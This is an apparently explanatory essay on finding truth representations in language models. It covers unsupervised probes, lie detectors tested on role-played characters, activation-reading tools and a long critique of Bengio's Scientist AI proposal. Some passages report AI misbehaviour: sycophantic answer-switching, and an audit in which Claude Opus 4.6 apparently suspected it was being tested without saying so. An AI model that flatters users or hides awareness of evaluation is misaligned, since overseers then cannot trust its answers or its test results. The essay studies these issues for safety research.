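A reporter that ought to read a truth signal may learn a different one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the signal without labels, which would avoid copying people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they took yes-or-no questions and gave the model two versions of each, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They trained a probe to assign these versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimize

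$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe for assigning 50% to both, which doesn't indicate which one is true. Across six models and ten datasets, this method was four percentage points more accurate on average than prompting the models directly.

But the formula doesn't refer to truth. On the sugar claim, a probe can reach a loss of zero by assigning 1 to "yes" because most people say so, or by assigning 1 to "no" because the trials found no effect. More generally, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe that follows the division has a loss of zero.

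They also showed that this happens in practice. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive, and they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, which was unrelated to the correct answer. Probes trained without labels tended to learn Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still found the sentiment, so the model represented both, and the failure was in the probes trained without labels. As in the experiments of Canavan and colleagues, a method without labels picked out the feature that was more prominent in the network's activity.

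Labels help only if they separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier truth and lie probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of these probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 when each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer followed the character's prompt. But a probe could achieve this by recognising the prompt. When the experimenters put both answers after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

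To find out what the probes had learned, the experimenters paired correct answers that broke a formatting instruction with incorrect answers that followed it. For example, the model was told to write its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidates were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception sorted answers backwards in other tests. The probes had learned to detect disobedience, because a model trained to be honest usually breaks an instruction when it lies.

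The experimenters then trained a new probe on examples that included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the character's prompt, which is good evidence that the signal exists and that a probe trained on better-chosen data can find it. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on the tests for likelihood, obedience and a character's belief, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

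A probe for popular belief would probably do as well as the new one on these questions. The experimenters kept only questions that the models answered correctly in their default role, and most concerned topics such as the shape of the Earth, on which nearly all reference texts agree. The new probe can therefore distinguish a flat-earther's belief from the model's default belief, but the test does not cover misconceptions that the default assistant shares.

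Ying and colleagues found a similar failure when they changed the reason for a false answer. Probes trained on their five kinds of truth transferred well among those kinds, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model switched to an answer the user had endorsed. They did no better when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements the unexpected ones. A probe trained on this reversed case scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it had partly learned what the user expected to hear.

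A probe trained on all these situations together worked on all of them, so probes trained on a single situation may transfer poorly even if a general signal exists. This helps to reconcile some results that seem to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures when probes move between tasks in three small models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". If some signals are general and others are specific to a task, a probe will learn a mixture, and its success on a new task will depend on how similar that task is to its training data.

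Two other results from Ying and colleagues suggest that a general truth signal is of limited use. Chat-trained models separated sycophancy from the other kinds of truth more than their base versions did. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on most of the ordinary kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before chat training and 0.62 after it. Pushing the network's activity along the general direction also made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The network may therefore carry a general truth signal without using it to answer.

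### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels mostly avoided copying its mistakes on language tasks when the loss favoured confident answers and the prompt didn't reveal the weaker model's answer. Under these conditions, a GPT-4-family model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed about as well as GPT-3.5. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the strong models closed only around 10% of the gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

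This is the most direct test of simulation against translation, but the weak models made mistakes because they lacked ability. A student that learned from their labels and fell back on popular belief would also correct most of these mistakes, because popular belief is right about most things that GPT-2 gets wrong. The confidence loss doesn't favor truth either. It trains the student to favor its own confident predictions over the labels, so if the student confidently predicted a misconception, the loss would preserve it even when the supervisor's label was correct. A test that separates truth from popular belief would need a supervisor whose errors are popular ones, such as a group of parents labeling questions about sugar.

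### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question, whereas the reporter in ELK should be able to answer any question. The existing tools closest to such a reporter turn a network's activations (the lists of numbers that represent its internal state) into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, nearby words in the text, and simple properties, such as "Is this statement true?"

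One test of the oracles used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Another test used models trained on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. The oracle was given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For models with public weights, it got about 14% of the details right, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it got 35% right.

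The second test matters because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Such an oracle would be much like a human simulator. If asked about sugar, it could recover the question from the activations and then give its own answer, whatever the other model represented. The test with invented people rules out this explanation, since their details weren't in the prompt. It doesn't separate truth from assertion, though, because the model had learned those details from biographies and interviews that all agreed.

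Premise 1 can also fail here if the training labels for the truth questions contain common misconceptions. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often make wrong guesses without indicating uncertainty.

A newer approach doesn't require anyone to know what the activations contain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Signs of this suspicion appeared more often in descriptions from test transcripts than in those from real use.

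The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable because both networks are first trained on another Claude model's summaries of the text. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this initial training matters by replacing the summaries with false descriptions written by Claude. After the full training, 99.3% of the resulting tool's claims were implausible, but it still accounted for 68% of the variation in a small Qwen model's activations, compared with 70% for a tool that started with the normal summaries. Even with the normal summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved.

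Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about details 24% of the time. But the small experiment shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee translation, since the two networks can develop a code that people misread. The starting summaries also describe the model's input text, so the tool begins closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator.

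In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic is putting more work into monitoring activations, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Researchers can test a description of a model's activity by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Opus 4.6's activity as it planned a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state, and the poem changed as intended about half the time. The same method could test for a truth variable. Researchers could edit a description to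 say that sugar makes children hyperactive. If this changed the model's forecast of a placebo-controlled trial but not its forecast of what parents will write, the description would have captured something other than popular belief.

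## Scientist AI: whether writing truth as a separate variable prevents the shortcut

Probes and activation readers search a trained network for a truth variable it may not contain. Scientist AI is a proposal to build the variable in from the start. Its main author is Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, who set up a nonprofit called LawZero to develop it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the design, explains why better-calibrated prediction would not be enough. A model trained on sentences like "AI will never surpass humans" can learn how often people write them. But users mostly want to know whether the claim is true, and the text is only evidence that someone made it.

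### A predictor without goals

The design centres on a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement and some context, both in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Each statement has its own yes-or-no variable, so "sugar makes children hyperactive" and "a parent wrote in 2024 that sugar makes children hyperactive" are separate variables.

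Bengio and colleagues define the ideal answer with Bayes' rule. They start from a prior $P_0$ over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and suggest a prior that favours short programs. Conditioning on a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records gives the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

the probability of a statement $y$ in context $x$ given everything in the data. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the network's answer, $Q(y \mid x)$, only approximates it.

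Training rewards the network only for fitting the fixed dataset, not for anything that happens once people use its answers. In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio contrasted this with training an AI with reinforcement learning to predict well in the future. Such a system could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, for example by getting humans to kill each other.

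Separate code around the Predictor checks each answer before releasing it. The code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

All this removes flattery as a cause of collapse, because no grader's approval shapes the answers. But collapse can still happen without a grader. A language model that has only been pretrained has never had one, and it still answers with what people would write.

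### How the sugar claim enters the dataset

Requirement 3.25 of the 2026 paper allows training only on data in which every record is marked as a factual observation or a communication act. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something, with the venue and date, without implying that the statement is true. Ordinary text becomes communication acts by default. In a 2025 talk, Bengio called this conversion a "truthification pipeline", because it replaces a sentence that may be false with a true one about who wrote it. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded as something the society's FAQ stated in 2025.

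Material on the sugar claim would probably come out like this:

| Material | Record in the dataset | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's forum post | This parent wrote, on this date, that sugar makes children hyperactive | Communication act |
| Ansel's article | Ansel wrote in 2022 that it does not | Communication act |
| The conclusion of the 1995 meta-analysis | Its authors wrote that they found no significant effect | Communication act |
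| A test score from the three-diet trial | This child got this score in this week | Factual observation |
| A mother's rating of her son in the placebo study | She gave him this rating | Could be either |

Bengio counts claims in scientific papers as communication acts, so even the meta-analysis is one. The mother's rating is harder to classify because it is a measurement for the researchers but also something she said, and in that study it depended on what the researchers had told her about the drink.

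No row contains "X is false" in factual syntax. Nobody can directly measure whether sugar makes children in general hyperactive, so on a strict reading of the definition the Predictor has to infer it. But the paper uses the definition more loosely when it gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, since astronomers inferred this from many measurements. If such well-established conclusions count as facts, the factual syntax partly means "experts agree", which is close to the confusion it is supposed to prevent.

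Bengio and colleagues set requirements for this step but gave no algorithm. In the interview, Bengio said that engineers would choose the mark for whole databases, so nobody would have to check each statement.

### The variable behind every assertion

Most of what people want to ask about appears in the data only as assertions. Requirement 4.6 addresses this through a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that could help explain a record. The Predictor then assigns them probabilities. Whenever the record is a communication act that asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. It can add others, such as "this parent expects sugar to affect children".

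Suppose the Predictor gives X a probability $p$, and a record has probability $a$ if X is true and $b$ if it is false. The predicted probability of the record is then $pa+(1-p)b$. If training minimizes the negative logarithm of that number, the record pushes $p$ up or down in proportion to

$$\frac{a-b}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Bengio and colleagues leave the loss function open, and the figures here are invented. Let $p$ be 0.5. If a parent's post is 80% likely when X is true and 75% likely when it is false, its push on $p$ is +0.06. A trial that finds no effect might be 5% likely if X is true and 95% likely if it is false. Its push is −1.8, about 28 times as strong and in the other direction. A post that is equally likely either way doesn't move $p$.

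So the requirement guarantees that the network has a variable called "sugar makes children hyperactive" and has to give it a probability. It can't guarantee that the network uses this variable to explain the data. If a variable for popular belief already explained the posts, the network would learn little from them about whether the claim is true, much as learning an easy feature can keep a network from learning a harder one. If nothing in the data depended on whether the claim is true, the exact posterior would stay at the prior, but a network would still output a probability based on what it had learned from other claims.

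### Two assumptions about what fills the variable

Bengio and colleagues need two assumptions to conclude that a variable labelled as truth actually represents truth, and they say both need testing. One, Assumption 4.10, is that with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically include hidden facts that are central to explaining the records.

The argument for representing truth separately is partly that what people write depends on what they believe, which generally depends on the state of the world. It is also that one fact can explain assertions by many sources, while a model made only of assertions has to account for each context separately. Facts also constrain one another, since a claim and its negation can't both be true, even though it can be true that one person asserted the claim and another denied it.

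In the interview, Bengio gave the example of a dataset in which many people say that the Earth is flat. Given everything else in the data, the best explanation is that these people hold a false belief. Rob Wiblin, the host, objected that current models already reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said that they still absorb the biases that most people share, and that Scientist AI would be less likely to adopt them.

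Assumption 4.10 covers any property of the world other than a communication act, so it also covers popular belief. Bengio's examples in the interview include what a person actually thinks. "Most parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive" explains many parents' posts as compactly as X does, and as the bit counts for testimony showed, a model can't distinguish the two from reports alone. Assumption 4.10 could therefore hold even if the truth variable for X played no part in explaining the posts. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, so preventing the shortcut depends mostly on the other assumption.

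Assumption 4.11 is that with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the evidence justifies it. In support, Bengio and colleagues cite the language skills of existing models and what they call semantic anchoring. A variable named "sugar makes children hyperactive" has to agree with paraphrases and translations of the claim, with its implications and contradictions, and with the measurements. A variable with a different hidden meaning would fit these poorly, and describing the exceptions would take extra bits.

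Anchoring is a good reason to expect that the variable won't mean something arbitrary. It is a weaker reason to expect that the variable won't mean "reliable sources say that X". Reliable sources say much the same thing in English and French, and they mostly accept what follows from their claims, so this meaning would pass nearly all the checks that "X is true" would pass. It would fail where a measurement contradicts the sources, or where nobody has drawn a conclusion that follows from what they say. Those cases may be a small part of the data.

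Bengio and colleagues also argue that because the same words name the fact and the content of the assertion, the network is most efficient when it uses one representation for both. Sharing could help or hurt, because it carries over the meaning of the claim but might also carry over how often people assert it.

### What the design does to the cost of translation

The design looks stronger against the argument that translation is complicated. Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor whose hidden variables had no names, so a reporter needed extra bits to translate them into human concepts. In Scientist AI, as Bengio points out in the interview, a sentence names every hidden variable. The Predictor has to learn English anyway to read its data, and people can question it in factual syntax without training a separate reporter. Much of the extra complexity of translation therefore seems to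 disappear, although nobody has measured this.

However, some of the difficulty may only have moved inside the network, which still has to turn activity that no sentence describes into a probability for each sentence. If the network tracks children's behaviour in finer terms than English, some part of it must convert those terms into a probability for X. That part could translate them, or it could work out what an informed person would say. Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs the network can't put into words may stay hidden, and they describe ELK as only partly mitigated. They add that the hidden statements feed into the final prediction, so a statement that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss.

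The Predictor also contains a human simulator by design, because it has to answer questions in communication-act syntax. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary language model. Christiano's argument about reuse therefore still applies. A network that can already predict what any source would write may need few extra bits to answer factual questions by predicting what a reliable source would write.

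Since training doesn't score answers against a grader's opinion, the impossibility results of Friedl and colleagues don't obviously apply. The closest equivalent to their evaluator is the engineer who decides which databases count as factual. If one of these databases contains consistent errors, the Predictor fits the data best by learning the errors as facts. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference, which is plausible if the errors are random.

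### "True" or "what reliable sources say"

Wiblin asked whether the system could learn without any verified facts, and Bengio said no. The content of these facts hardly matters, because their purpose is to teach the network a way to express how things are. People can then use it to ask about subjects that theorems don't cover, such as psychology, where the data contain only assertions. Machine-checked proofs and the outputs of computer programs are the easiest verified facts to get, and scientific measurements can be added with some care about noise and cheating.

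In fields like mathematics, though, reliable sources are nearly always right. Suppose a network could interpret the factual mark as either "this is true" (the literal meaning) or "reliable sources say this" (the expert meaning), and that the literal meaning takes 10,000 more bits to describe (again an invented figure). If reliable sources are right about 99.9% of the factual records, the expert meaning needs an extra 0.011 bits per record, so the literal meaning gives the shorter total description only after about 877,000 records. If the sources are right about 95% of the records, it takes about 35,000. If they are always right, no number of records is enough. The choice of subjects for the factual records may therefore matter more than the number of records.

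Program outputs are a better case than this suggests, because nobody has written about most of them. A network can predict them only by working out what the program does. But it could learn to do that for programs and still rely on trusted sources for questions about people. A probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on easy number comparisons did not reliably pick out truth elsewhere when another feature was more prominent. A network that uses the factual syntax throughout its training should do better than a probe, but it also has to generalize from one subject to another.

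Facts chosen because people agree on them would be worse still. Wiblin suggested that a rough first version could use language models to collect statements that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that an early version like this was exactly the plan, though he probably didn't mean to endorse that particular filter. A network can't learn the difference between truth and general agreement from statements that nearly everyone accepts. The most useful records would be measurements on questions that reliable sources got wrong, such as data from trials that overturned accepted treatments.

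Wiblin also asked whether what the system learned from the hard sciences would carry over to psychology. Bengio answered that if it didn't, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, as we would want. This is right for an exact posterior that is spread over different meanings of a statement. If X has a probability of 10% under the literal meaning and 90% under the expert one, and the two meanings are equally likely, the answer is 50%. But a network that has settled on the expert meaning will give a probability near 0 or 1 when the experts agree.

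### The exact posterior and the network that approximates it

The same distinction helps with an objection from a commenter on the forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The commenter suggested that several world models might fit the data and give different but consistent answers to our questions, leaving the AI free to pick one. The exact posterior averages over all the models that fit, weighted by their probability, so there is no choice to make.

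The weights can still be misleading. If two models predict every possible observation equally well, no data will change their relative probability, so it depends only on the prior. If the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit, a model that is 20 bits shorter stays about a million times as probable as the other. The original argument for collapse can therefore apply even to the ideal that the network is supposed to approximate. It doesn't apply to the sugar example, because trials can distinguish the models, but it could apply to questions that nobody can test.

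Simplicity bias acts on the network. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero for the exact posterior and above zero for everything else. If training reached zero, simplicity bias would have no different models to choose between, so premise 1 would fail. Real training stops before zero, where very different networks can have similar small losses. For example, a network that follows the experts everywhere might differ from the posterior on one training query in 10,000, with a loss of two bits each time, which averages 0.0002 bits per query. If another network had the literal meaning but its small errors on everything else averaged more than that, training would favour the one that follows the experts.

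Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the share of questions people ask on which the network makes a confident mistake falls towards zero. A confident mistake is, for example, giving a statement a probability above 95% when the exact posterior gives it less than 90%. But the proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on nearly all of those questions, so it can't show that training overcomes a bias towards simpler functions. Questions about misconceptions that nobody has noticed may also be so rare that the network could get them wrong for a long time.

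### Withholding without lying

Bengio's reply to the ELK problem is that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. In the 2025 talk, Bengio treated the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or, for intermediate probabilities, "unknown". It learns from statements that are certain, and as data and computation grow, it should recognise more of what follows from them. At worst, it confirms only what humans would say can be deduced and answers "unknown" to the rest. According to the slides for another talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), the classifier could learn the facts of human science or any larger set of truths, and we could trust its confident answers in either case.

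For a safety check, this may be enough. The surrounding code rejects any action that the Predictor can't confidently rate as low-risk. Future harm is rarely certain, so the question is whether its probability under the exact posterior lies in some range. That question has a definite answer, even if the network can only estimate it.

The reply in effect allows the network to be a human simulator, as long as it isn't confident beyond its limits. This works only if every statement the network learns to treat as true is in fact true. The network could instead learn "what reliable sources say", which could fit all the certain training statements equally well but also includes the sources' mistakes. It would then repeat those mistakes with confidence. Bengio and colleagues would presumably answer that the hidden truth variables and the demand for coherence push training away from this, but then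 the reply depends on their two assumptions.

Such mistakes also matter for the paper's safety argument because they can occur together. In one example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm occurs only if it passes 10,000 dangerous replies as safe. If 1% of networks with a similar loss make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one network in $10^{20{,}000}$ makes them all. The paper offers this as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But if reliable sources wrongly describe a certain kind of reply as harmless, a network that follows them could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

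Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic collapse of meaning could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because nothing in training rewards harm. But simplicity bias doesn't depend on such a reward. Mingard and colleagues found it even in untrained networks, so a network might already be biased towards a simpler meaning before training starts.

### Criticism and tests

When a listener at the 2025 talk asked which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out. He proposed testing whether the variables mean what a normal language model would take them to mean. These tests would catch an arbitrary meaning but might not catch the expert meaning, because nobody has established whether normal models follow the truth or the more reliable texts.

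The commenter who raised the problem of several world models also thought the line between agents and non-agents was too sharp, because a system that classifies chess moves becomes a player once someone treats its outputs as moves. One reader of a forum post about the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), doubted that a system that answers questions could compete with one that acts. Another expected many people to ask a Scientist AI how to build something more dangerous.

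The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment, mostly as plans. LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune a larger existing model to see whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. One obstacle was that most of the open-weight models LawZero had already tried got worse at standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because the models had overfitted those benchmarks.

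Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch. The results would also be harder to interpret, because the model would start with whatever meaning of "true" it had learned from ordinary text.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing their assumptions by asking about the same claim in both kinds of syntax, paraphrasing or translating it, checking its implications, and trying the factual syntax on subjects that the training data covered mostly through assertions. A network could pass without a truth variable. For the sugar claim, a network that had learned the expert meaning would answer that parents blame sugar and that sugar is not to blame.

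A harder test would use claims that the reliable sources got wrong. Researchers could train a model on text from before a correction, mark the measurements available at the time as factual, and ask about the claim in factual syntax. For the sugar claim, they would give the model the children's scores from the first controlled trials but none of the articles that interpreted them. A model with the expert meaning would reproduce the accepted view of the time, while one with a truth variable should assign it a lower probability.
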